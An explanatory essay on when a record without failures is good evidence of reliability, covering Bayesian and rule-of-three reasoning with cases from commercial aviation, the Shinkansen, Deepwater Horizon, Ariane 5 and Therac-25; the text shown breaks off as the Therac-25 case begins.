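# When a record without failures is good evidence of reliability: commercial aviation, other mature technologies and AI

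## What a clean record is evidence of

A failure-free record is a specified amount of operation with no recorded failure of a specified kind, such as ten years without a derailment or a million flights without a crash. Regulators, insurers and passengers all rely on such records to judge whether a technology is safe, and often they are right to. In other cases, a long record without failures shows almost nothing. The difference matters most where failures are rare and terrible, because nobody wants to collect a large sample of them. Commercial aviation has the best data on when such records are good evidence. Self-driving cars and general-purpose AI models have made the question urgent again, because their histories are short and their makers change them often.

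Most people would reasonably take the record of Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed railway between Tokyo and Osaka, as a sign of safety. It opened in 1964 and has carried about 7.0 billion people. According to Central Japan Railway's *About the Shinkansen*, no accident has killed or injured a passenger on board, a claim that leaves out people on platforms and on the track. *Safety and Convenience*, a history of the bullet trains on the website Nippon.com, says that no derailment or collision has ever killed a passenger on the whole full-standard network. Confidence in the trains also rests on the measures taken to prevent accidents. An automatic control system acts when one train approaches another on the same track, and Central Japan Railway's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) puts the company's safety-related investment since its foundation at 4.8 trillion yen.

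The companies behind the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon also had a good record in April 2010. BP, which was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had low worker injury rates. The rig held every certificate it needed, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*. On the evening of 20 April, its captain was showing officials from both companies around the rig when the drilling crew noticed abnormal pressures in the pipe leading to the well. The blowout that followed killed eleven people, and the rig sank two days later.

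In *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found faults in the blowout preventer, a device on the sea floor that a crew can close to seal a well. Some of the faults were there before the crew lowered the device to the well. Its emergency system had two control pods, so that it would still work if one failed. In one pod, a wiring fault drained a battery and disabled the pod. In the other, a wiring fault made two coils oppose each other instead of working together to open a valve. The valve probably opened on the day of the explosion only because another drained battery had disabled one of the coils. Even then the well stayed open, because the drillpipe had buckled inside the device and the cutting ram could not close. The companies tested the blowout preventer every week, but the tests covered only the parts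 needed for daily drilling and could not find the faults in the emergency system. Neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practices called for testing that system.

### Failures, accidents and exposure

A failure occurs when a system does not do what its specification requires. An accident is an event in operation that does serious harm. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counts an event as an aircraft accident if, between the time the first person boards and the time the last person leaves, someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. A precursor, or near miss, is a recorded event that could have led to an accident but did not. For example, Transocean, the owner of Deepwater Horizon, logged 121 well-control events across its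 business in 2009 and classed 71 of them as kicks, which are unwanted inflows into a well that can develop into blowouts.

Exposure is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, counted in flights, hours, miles or uses. A demand is one occasion on which the system must work, such as a flight or a trip. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can greatly change how long a record looks. For the Shinkansen's seven billion passengers, the train run is a better unit than the passenger, because a derailment would endanger everyone on the train at once. In fiscal 2023 the line carried about 432,000 passengers a day on 372 trains, or roughly 1,160 per train. If the trains had always been that full, 7.0 billion passengers would amount to about six million runs, which is still a long record but less than a thousandth of the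 passenger count.

Aviation statisticians usually count departures for a similar reason. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), accidents track departures more closely than hours in the air. Landing takes up about 1% of flight time but accounts for 35% of fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounts for 10%. An airline that doubled its flying hours by lengthening its routes would therefore come nowhere near doubling its risk of a fatal accident.

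Reliability is also different from safety. A reliable system does what its specification requires, and a safe one does no harm. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew closed a device called the diverter, which worked as set and sent the rising oil and gas along its standard route into a separator on the rig. The separator was not designed for a blowout, and within moments hydrocarbons were escaping onto the rig at four points. The opposite case is more familiar. A train that brakes for a false alarm has failed as transport but hurt nobody. Reliability and safety are more closely linked in an airliner than in most machines, because an aircraft in trouble cannot simply stop.

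### The test of evidence

A clean record is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that an unsafe system would probably have produced a different one. The weekly tests on Deepwater Horizon were poor evidence about its emergency system because they would have given the same results whether that system was sound or broken.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the test exact. In its odds form it runs:

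*odds of safe against unsafe, after the record = odds before the record × (probability of this record if safe ÷ probability of this record if unsafe)*

The odds before the record are the assessor's prior odds, and the odds after it are the posterior odds. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the record doesn't change the assessor's odds, however many years it covers.

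Suppose an assessor thinks a new device equally likely to be safe, failing on average once in a million demands, or unsafe, failing once in a thousand. The prior odds are then one to one. Let the device get through 1,000 demands without a failure. A safe device would do so with probability 0.999, and an unsafe one with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, which is about 0.37. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, and the assessor should now be 73% confident that the device is safe. Other records give other answers:

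| Clean record | Chance of it if the device is unsafe | Confidence that the device is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 90% | 52% |
| 1,000 demands | 37% | 73% |
| 5,000 demands | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 demands, but observers notice only one failure in ten | 61% | 62% |

The last two rows describe what would look like the same record in a company's files. Poor observation turns strong evidence into something weaker than a properly watched run of 1,000. The prior matters as well. An assessor who began by thinking the unsafe device a hundred times likelier than the safe one would end up, after 5,000 well-watched demands, only about 60% confident of safety. (Statisticians who would rather not choose a prior have a shortcut, the rule of three, for turning a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate.)

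### The airline record

Airliners are the usual example of a technology with a deserved reputation for reliability, and accident figures support that reputation. In its March 2026 safety report, the International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. There was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

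So the record of aviation as a whole is nearly failure-free, but not entirely. This makes the risk easier to estimate, since a few accidents a year give a more precise rate than none would. It also helps us judge how much a period without accidents shows. In 2025, IATA recorded no accidents in which a crew lost control of an aircraft in flight. Such accidents are a leading cause of deaths, and only one earlier year, 2020, had none. Among large jets alone, Boeing's regional figures for 2016 to 2025 contain six fatal accidents of this type, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, about 55% of years would pass without one even if safety had not improved. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* warns that figures from a single year may mislead, and uses ten-year averages for this reason.

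Many individual aircraft types have a clean record, although the industry as a whole does not. Boeing lists no hull losses (aircraft destroyed, or damaged and never repaired) for the Boeing 717, 747-8 and 787 or the Airbus A220, A330neo and A380. The older Airbus A340 has had two hull losses, neither fatal.

These zeros vary widely in how much evidence of safety they provide. The 747-8 has made fewer than a million departures. A type as safe as the recent airline average would complete a million flights without a fatal accident about 84% of the time, and a type three times as dangerous would still do so 59% of the time. The 747-8 may well be very safe, but its clean record is weak evidence of that. People are convinced mostly by the other things they know about it, including how much it shares with earlier aircraft. The sociologist John Downer bases his account of aviation's safety on the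 industry's reluctance to depart from designs it already knows.

The zero for the 787 depends on a classification rule. In June 2025 Air India flight 171, a 787, lost engine thrust and crashed shortly after take-off, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. IATA includes the crash in its figures. Boeing and Airbus leave out accidents whose cause investigators have not yet classified, so Boeing lists three fatal jet accidents for 2025 where IATA counts four. India told its Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report on the crash needed another two to three weeks, as James reported in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (2026). The rule has some justification, because the manufacturers use their statistics to rank known causes. But a reader could wrongly take the zero to mean that no 787 had ever crashed, so a failure-free record needs to state which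 kind of failure it covers.

Definitions can also make a record look worse than it is. IATA counts damage as an accident when repairs cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, and it has not raised the dollar figure for inflation since 2005. Some damage that would have been too minor to count twenty years ago therefore counts now.

### The sunrise, and four conditions

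The mathematics of clean records dates from the eighteenth century, and its best-known example is the sunrise. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace leads up to it with a simpler problem in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. This result was certain if both balls are white and had a probability of one quarter if only one is. If the two cases were equally likely at the start, the all-white urn is now four times as likely as the mixed one, and the probability of white on a third draw is nine tenths.

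Laplace replaced the two possible urns with a continuous range for the sunrise. The unknown chance of a sunrise on any given day could be anything from zero to one, and he gave every value equal weight at the start. He then weighted each value by how probable it made the observed record, and averaged. After *n* successes in a row and no failures, the chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Laplace put the beginning of history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, which makes the odds 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow. The naturalist Buffon had started from different assumptions and put the chance of failure at one in 2 to the power *n*. The same record of twenty sunrises therefore gives a chance of failure of less than one in a million by Buffon's calculation and one in 22 by Laplace's.

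Laplace's formula suits a person who knows only the count of past sunrises. Laplace himself wrote that the odds of another are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. Knowledge of the mechanism can also lower confidence. An engineer who had opened the control pods on Deepwater Horizon and traced the wires would have put little trust in the clean weekly tests.

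A few pages earlier, Laplace described a case in which the count is useless. If a gambler changes the coin before every throw, earlier throws are no evidence about later ones, and it would be absurd to take them into account. A manufacturer that keeps replacing its product under the same name is in a similar position, except that the new product usually resembles the old one to some unknown degree.

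A clean record is good evidence of safety, then, when four conditions hold:

1. The record contains enough independent exposure that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would probably have failed at least once.
2. The design, and the mix of conditions and inputs that it meets in use, remain close to what they were while the record built up.
3. Somebody would have noticed and recorded the failures if they had happened.
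4. Engineers understand the ways in which the system can fail well enough to judge whether past operation would have brought them out.

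## How much failure-free operation supports how strong a claim

### The rule of three

Take a device that has got through *n* demands without a failure. Suppose that it fails with the same probability *p* on every demand, and that the demands are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of the clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of the observed clean record, so it solves

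(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, hence

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can put the death rate below about 3% on that evidence, but no lower. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a short 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, made the rule popular in medicine. The RAND Corporation used the same arithmetic to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability.

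Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.6, so the same claim needs a longer record. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives both multipliers for software. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 failure-free demands at the 95% level and 46,000 at the 99% level. For a program that runs continuously, the record is counted in hours instead of demands. Failures in the record also raise the bound. At the 95% level, the multiplier is 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

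The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If a device has met 1,000 demands without failing, a failure rate much above three in a thousand would have made that record surprising, but the true rate might be one in a million. Calculating the probability that the device is safe, or that the next thousand demands will pass without a failure, requires a prior.

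### From a clean past to a clean future

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, worked out the forecast for an assessor who starts with no opinion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give every possible failure rate *r* equal weight at the start. After *t* hours without a failure, each rate keeps weight in proportion to the chance that it would have produced those clean hours, which is e^(−*rt*). High rates lose nearly all their weight and low rates keep most of theirs. The chance of getting through a further *t′* hours is e^(−*rt′*) for any given rate, and averaging it over the new weights gives

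*chance of no failure in the next t′ hours = t/(t + t′)*

If *t′* equals *t*, the probability of no failure is one half, so a machine that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of getting through the next ten. The assessor can be 95% sure of no failure only over a further period one nineteenth as long as the record, or about six months for the ten-year machine.

This is Laplace's sunrise calculation applied to continuous time instead of a count of days. It also agrees with the rule of three, because under the same flat prior the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*t*. Frequentist and Bayesian methods therefore give the same 95% upper bound for a failure-free record, provided that the prior is flat.

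Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about what they have built. So they also considered priors that reflect such knowledge. Suppose a system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the developer can test it for only a thousand. They looked for priors that would let a failure-free test establish this claim. One of the weakest they found already gave the system a 46% chance of surviving the million hours, and a thousand hours without failure raised this to 50%. In such a case, nearly all the confidence comes from whatever justified the prior.

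### What the airline numbers support

The recent industry average is one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. A single aircraft type would need three times that many flights without a fatal accident, or about 17 million, to show at the 95% level that it does better. The world's airlines together fly that many in under six months, but one type takes far longer, and small fleets never reach that total. Concorde flew passengers for 24 years before its only fatal crash and came nowhere near 17 million flights.

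A good aircraft could also easily fail this test. A type twice as safe as the average would have only a 22% chance of completing 17 million departures without a fatal accident. Even a type ten times as safe as the average would have about a 25% chance of at least one fatal accident in that many departures, so failing the test is weak evidence against a type.

The Boeing 787 had made roughly 5 million flights without a fatal accident before Air India flight 171 crashed on 12 June 2025. Boeing's yearly accident summary doesn't list departures by type, so this estimate starts from the company's announcement on 30 April 2025 that the fleet had made nearly 5 million flights and flown more than 30 million hours in just under fourteen years of service (Boeing, 2025). According to Boeing's South Carolina site, the fleet makes about 2,100 flights a day, so the six weeks between the announcement and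 the crash added about 90,000 flights.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the 787's fatal accident rate that day was three in 5 million flights, or one in 1.7 million, more than three times the industry average. A type exactly as safe as the average would have had such a record 41% of the time, and a type twice as dangerous 17% of the time. The 787's clean record therefore ruled out a very dangerous aircraft, but it could not distinguish an excellent aircraft from one somewhat worse than average. Lowering the bound to the industry average would have taken about 17 million flights without a fatal accident, or 22 years at the fleet's 2,100 flights a day.

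After the crash, the 787 had had one fatal accident in 5 million flights, and the industry's average rate would lead us to expect 0.9. The upper bound on its fatal accident rate rose from one in 1.7 million flights to about one in a million. This record gives little reason to think the 787 dangerous, just as its earlier flights without a fatal accident gave little reason to think it exceptionally safe.

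None of this depends on why the aircraft crashed, though the cause does affect which claims the accident counts against. If the investigators trace the crash to something other than the aircraft's design, an engineer judging the design can leave it out, but a passenger who wants to know the risk of flying on a 787 still has to count it. The investigators' report was still unfinished in mid-November 2026, although the Indian government had meant to give the Supreme Court a final draft in early October, according to IANS's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026).

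### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require much more reliability from an airliner's critical systems than any record of this size can show. Littlewood and Strigini cite the best-known requirement, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They explain that this is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

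Engineers call a requirement of this kind ultra-high reliability, meaning that the required failure rate is too low for any feasible test before service to demonstrate. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. According to Boeing, the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, so the whole fleet would need 38 years at that pace. Boeing has counted 1.97 billion hours since 1959, so if every Western-built jetliner since then had carried the same system without a failure, the record would still be a third too short. The 787's 30 million hours support a bound of one failure in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times higher than the required rate.

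*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines ways to shorten the testing a system needs before it enters service. One is to test many copies at once. The paper's example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. With one copy on test, the average wait for a failure is over a million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. Another way is to run the tests faster than real time, but this helps only with slow systems. A program that receives one input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need little more than a year of testing. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every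 second, so testing it at the same speed would save no time.

Developers might instead find faults, fix them, and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on one program. Removing its first six bugs had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

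Butler and Finelli's last case is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the three versions vote, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours, and ordinary testing can check the failure rate of each version. Without independence, the same versions could produce anything from no system failures to one every hundred hours or so. Independence looks doubtful, because in an experiment Butler and Finelli cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, since programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places.

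Testing the versions together can establish that they fail independently only if the programs are unreliable. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, so the developer would conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

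Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion after considering more kinds of evidence. They too found diminishing returns from fixing faults. In one military-style command and control program, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also considered the developer's record. If a company's methods have produced an ultra-reliable product five times out of five, and we start with no opinion of those methods, Laplace's formula gives a six in seven chance that the sixth will be ultra-reliable too. That is far too weak to support a claim about failure rates in the billionths, and in most cases nobody knows whether the first five products were ultra-reliable either. Combining a good process with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not by nearly the several factors of ten needed.

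A system may be as reliable as required before it enters service, but their argument is that nobody can know this yet. Even developers who reached the target, they wrote, would not know it until the product had seen "a very great deal of operational use". One solution is to require less reliability from any single system. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which forces designers to add separate protection.

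Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Computers had become much faster, so developers could simulate very long periods of operation more easily, and the number of test runs was less of an obstacle. The doubt had moved to whether the simulator resembles the real world and whether the software that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, though many readers thought they had. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect.

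### Does software fail at random?

All of these calculations treat failure as a matter of chance, which some engineers think is a mistake for software. Nobody can predict exactly when a bearing will wear out, but a program that gives the wrong answer to some input will give the same wrong answer every time it gets that input in identical circumstances. Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, who both work in the software safety industry, give two examples in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). One program adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, which makes the program fail. A tester who sees 65,535 correct runs will be very confident, but the next run is certain to go wrong. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February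 2020.

The usual answer is that the randomness comes from the program's inputs, and the program only responds to them. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, and Littlewood argued in 2016 that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that makes it fail. Butler and Finelli had similarly argued that software itself is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive by chance, so its errors do too. Daniels and Tudor called this reasoning flawed. Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that their examples violate the conditions for treating a series of trials as coin tosses. The mathematics would also fail for a coin with a built-in counter.

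Ladkin is right about the mathematics. The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, and a counter that carries over from run to run makes them dependent. But the rule's conditions are hard to meet, as his own earlier paper shows. The inputs in the record must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, each run must start with no relevant memory of earlier runs, and observers must have caught every failure. Some protection systems in nuclear plants come close, because they react to a short burst of readings and then return to their starting state. An operating system does not come close, because a fair trial would run from start-up to shut-down and hardly any such sequence of inputs occurs twice. Ladkin therefore thought it nearly infeasible to establish its reliability in this way.

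Software can also have hidden dependencies that a failure-free record doesn't reveal. Ladkin describes developers who had assured assessors that their software did not use satellite navigation signals and had deliberately tried to avoid depending on them. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours with good reception would have revealed this dependence.

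The critics also rely on a record without failures. Airliner software follows a standard called DO-178, which sets out how to develop and check the software but does not assign it a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend the standard by citing nearly thirty years of service in which no passenger jet was lost through such software failing to carry out its requirements. That record is impressive, but it depends heavily on how failure is defined. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as they acknowledge, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were dangerous. Using past service as evidence for the standard also requires judging how strong that evidence is, which again calls for statistics.

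### Counting exposure that comes in clumps

Few records consist of wholly independent demands. Flights through the same storm share the storm, and a thousand requests from one customer probably resemble each other. Survey statisticians deal with this by asking how many independent observations would carry as much information as the clustered ones. If *n* demands fall into clusters of *m*, and the outcomes of any two demands in a cluster have correlation ρ, then

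*effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

When ρ is zero, all *n* demands count. When ρ is one, every demand in a cluster shares the same fate and only the number of clusters counts. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a demand fails given that another demand in its cluster has failed. A million clean demands in clusters of 100 come out as follows:

| Correlation within a cluster | Effective number of demands | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
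|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 0.01 | 503,000 | 1 in 168,000 |
| 0.05 | 168,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 0.5 | 19,800 | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

A correlation of 0.05, which would look negligible in most fields, reduces the effective size of the record here by five sixths. It does so because the correlation multiplies *m* − 1 and the clusters are large. The Shinkansen's passengers are close to the bottom row, because everyone on a train is exposed to the same accidents.

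The formula describes the spread of an average. It is only a rough guide for a record with no failures, because the exact answer depends on the form of the dependence between failures. A harder problem is that a clean record contains no information about how failures cluster. The assessor has to estimate ρ from other evidence, such as failures of similar systems or knowledge of what the demands have in common.

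Operators often add up the hours of a whole fleet of identical products. This is fair when whatever triggers a failure reaches different copies at different times. Two 787s fly through different weather with different crews and suffer different wear, so an hour on each is a reasonable substitute for two hours on one. Adding up hours is not fair when copies share a trigger. A shared trigger can lead to what reliability engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts or copies fail together.

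If a thousand copies of the leap-day program had all started on 1 March 2016, they would have accumulated 35 million failure-free hours by the evening of 28 February 2020, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below one per 11 million hours. All thousand would fail the next day. Exposure to this fault should be counted in leap days, and those 35 million hours don't include one.

A counter is a little different, because its value depends on how long each copy has been running. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each give no assurance about the second hour, although the total is the same as for one copy running for a million hours. For faults that build up over time, the strength of the evidence depends on the longest uninterrupted run. If operators start their copies on different dates, the one that has run longest reaches the dangerous value first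 and can serve as a warning for the rest. There is no such warning if they start all the copies together, or restart them every night and then one day stop doing so.

An assessor who adds up failure-free operation across copies should therefore identify what event would reveal a fault and count how often that event occurred in the record.

### When more clean runs mean less confidence

The calculations so far apply when the assessor knows whether the runs are independent. Usually the assessor only suspects that they might not be. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in this situation further failure-free runs can eventually make the assessor less confident that the system is reliable.

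There are good reasons to suspect that failures cluster. Inputs tend to change gradually, so a system that starts receiving inputs it fails on may keep receiving them for a while. For example, a self-driving car may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, and an aircraft may meet air pockets that repeatedly strain its controls. A first failure can also corrupt a system's memory and cause the next.

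To describe such behaviour, Salako and Zhao take a model with two unknowns. One is *x*, the probability that a run fails. The other is λ, the probability that a run fails if the run before it failed. When λ equals *x*, the runs are independent. When λ is larger, failures come in bunches, and so do successes. For the overall share of failures to stay at *x*, the chance that a success leads on to a failure has to be *x*(1 − λ)/(1 − *x*). The chance of *n* clean runs is then the chance that the first succeeds, multiplied by the chance that each later success follows the last:

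(1 − *x*) × [1 − *x*(1 − λ)/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, the chance of a clean record is the familiar (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as the runs accumulate. If λ equals one, the expression in square brackets is one, and the chance stays at 1 − *x* however many runs there are, because the first success guarantees all the others. A test programme would look like this if all its cases were easy, or if observers missed every failure.

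Salako and Zhao do not require the assessor to state a full set of prior beliefs about *x* and λ. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the few prior beliefs an assessor can justify and computes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them and the record. A simpler calculation with invented numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose that an assessor begins with three possibilities in mind:

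- a 90% chance that the system is good, with independent runs and one failure in 100,000
- a 9% chance that it is poor, with independent runs and one failure in 1,000
- a 1% chance that it is bad, with one failure in 100, but that the runs are linked so tightly that success always follows success

The middle column of the table shows how confident the assessor should be that the system is good. In the last column, the assessor thinks from the start that a good system may have no faults, and splits the 90% equally between a fault-free system and one that fails once in 100,000 runs.

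| Clean runs | Confidence that the system is good | The same, if it may be fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 100,000 | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| 500,000 | 38% | 97.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 97.8% |

In the middle column, the first clean runs raise confidence because they rule out the poor system, which would soon have failed. A much longer clean record is suspicious, because a system that fails once in 100,000 runs would almost certainly fail at some point in a million. The linked system has a 99% chance of a clean record of any length, so the 1% suspicion that seemed negligible at the start becomes the only explanation that fits. The assessor should conclude that the tests were too easy or that somebody was missing the failures.

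This also explains another of Salako and Zhao's findings, that a system can sometimes earn more confidence with a few failures on its record than with none. In the example, one failure in 500,000 runs, followed by successes, would make the assessor almost certain that the system is good, because it shows that the tests can catch a fault and that one failure does not lead to others. In general, though, Salako and Zhao found that each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. They advise assessors to work out before testing whether they have enough confidence for failure-free results to help, because without it the testing is futile.

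The collapse doesn't happen in the last column, because a fault-free system is certain to produce a clean record of any length, so no run of successes can favor the linked system over it. As the record grows, confidence moves from the system that fails once in 100,000 runs to the fault-free one, and the total settles just below 98%. This result requires the assessor to have had a reason, before seeing the record, to think the system could be free of faults. That may be reasonable for a small program that engineers have checked line by line or proved correct, but it rarely is for a large one.

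The possibility that a system is fault-free also improves the long-range forecast. Under the flat prior, the chance of surviving a further period *t′* is *t*/(*t* + *t′*), which falls towards zero as *t′* grows, because that prior gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero. If an assessor thinks the system may be fault-free, the chance of survival never falls below their probability that it is, and failure-free operation raises that probability. Littlewood and Strigini argued in their 2011 retrospective that good engineering practice is best understood in terms of possible perfection. Methods that prevent, remove or rule out faults are evidence that a program may be perfect, but they give little direct evidence of whether an imperfect one fails once in a million hours or once in a billion.

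## Stable designs and stable conditions of use

A failure rate belongs to a particular design in a particular pattern of use. Engineers call this pattern the operational profile, meaning the conditions and inputs a system meets and how often it meets each one. The rule of three assumes that both the design and the profile stay the same. If either changes, the calculation is still correct for the past, but it may be little use for predicting future failures.

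### The same machine at another airport

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write the failure rate as a sum over types of demand:

*failure rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ*

Here *t* is the share of demands that are of a given type, and *q* is the chance that the system fails on a demand of that type. Moving a system to a new setting changes the *t* values, and redesigning it changes the *q* values.

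Suppose that an automatic landing system works at one airport for years and then moves, unaltered, to a colder one. The numbers are invented:

| Landing conditions | Chance of failure per landing | Share at the old airport | Share at the new airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 60% |
| Rain or crosswind | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9% | 35% |
| Ice on the runway | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
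| **All landings** | | **1 in 346,000** | **1 in 18,500** |

The system fails nearly nineteen times as often at the new airport, although nobody has changed it and it had already operated in every kind of weather that occurs there.

A clean record from the old airport would not reveal this. The system has a 75% chance of making 100,000 landings there without a failure, and the rule of three would then put its failure rate below 1 in 33,000. That bound is correct for the old airport, but the true rate at the new one is almost twice the bound. An assessor who had sorted the landings by weather would have seen the risk. Only about 100 of the 100,000 landings were on ice, and 100 landings without a failure show only that the system fails on less than about 3% of icy landings. If one landing in twenty is icy, failures on ice alone could be as frequent as 1 in 670 landings.

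The same arithmetic can also help the assessor, because a long clean record at the icy airport would be excellent evidence of reliability at the mild one. Stress testing relies on this. Testers deliberately include more of the demands they believe to be hard than normal use would, and a clean result then supports at least as strong a claim about gentler use. However, Salako and colleagues point out that the testers might be wrong about which demands are hard, or their artificial versions might differ from the real ones.

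### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 exposed its guidance software to a condition that had never occurred on the earlier Ariane 4. On its first launch, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

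One routine in that software aligned the system before launch. It calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4 did, so the number exceeded that limit and the software shut the unit down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

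The routine served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need this feature. The Board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The engineers had also considered the danger that numbers would outgrow their format. They protected four of the seven variables at risk and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those three in range.

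Every successful Ariane 4 flight was evidence that the routine worked at Ariane 4's speeds, but no number of such flights could show that it would work at Ariane 5's. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the fault, but the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers had sound technical reasons for replacing the real units with software models in the simulations of complete flights, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate testing or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

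### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, correspondence and government files.

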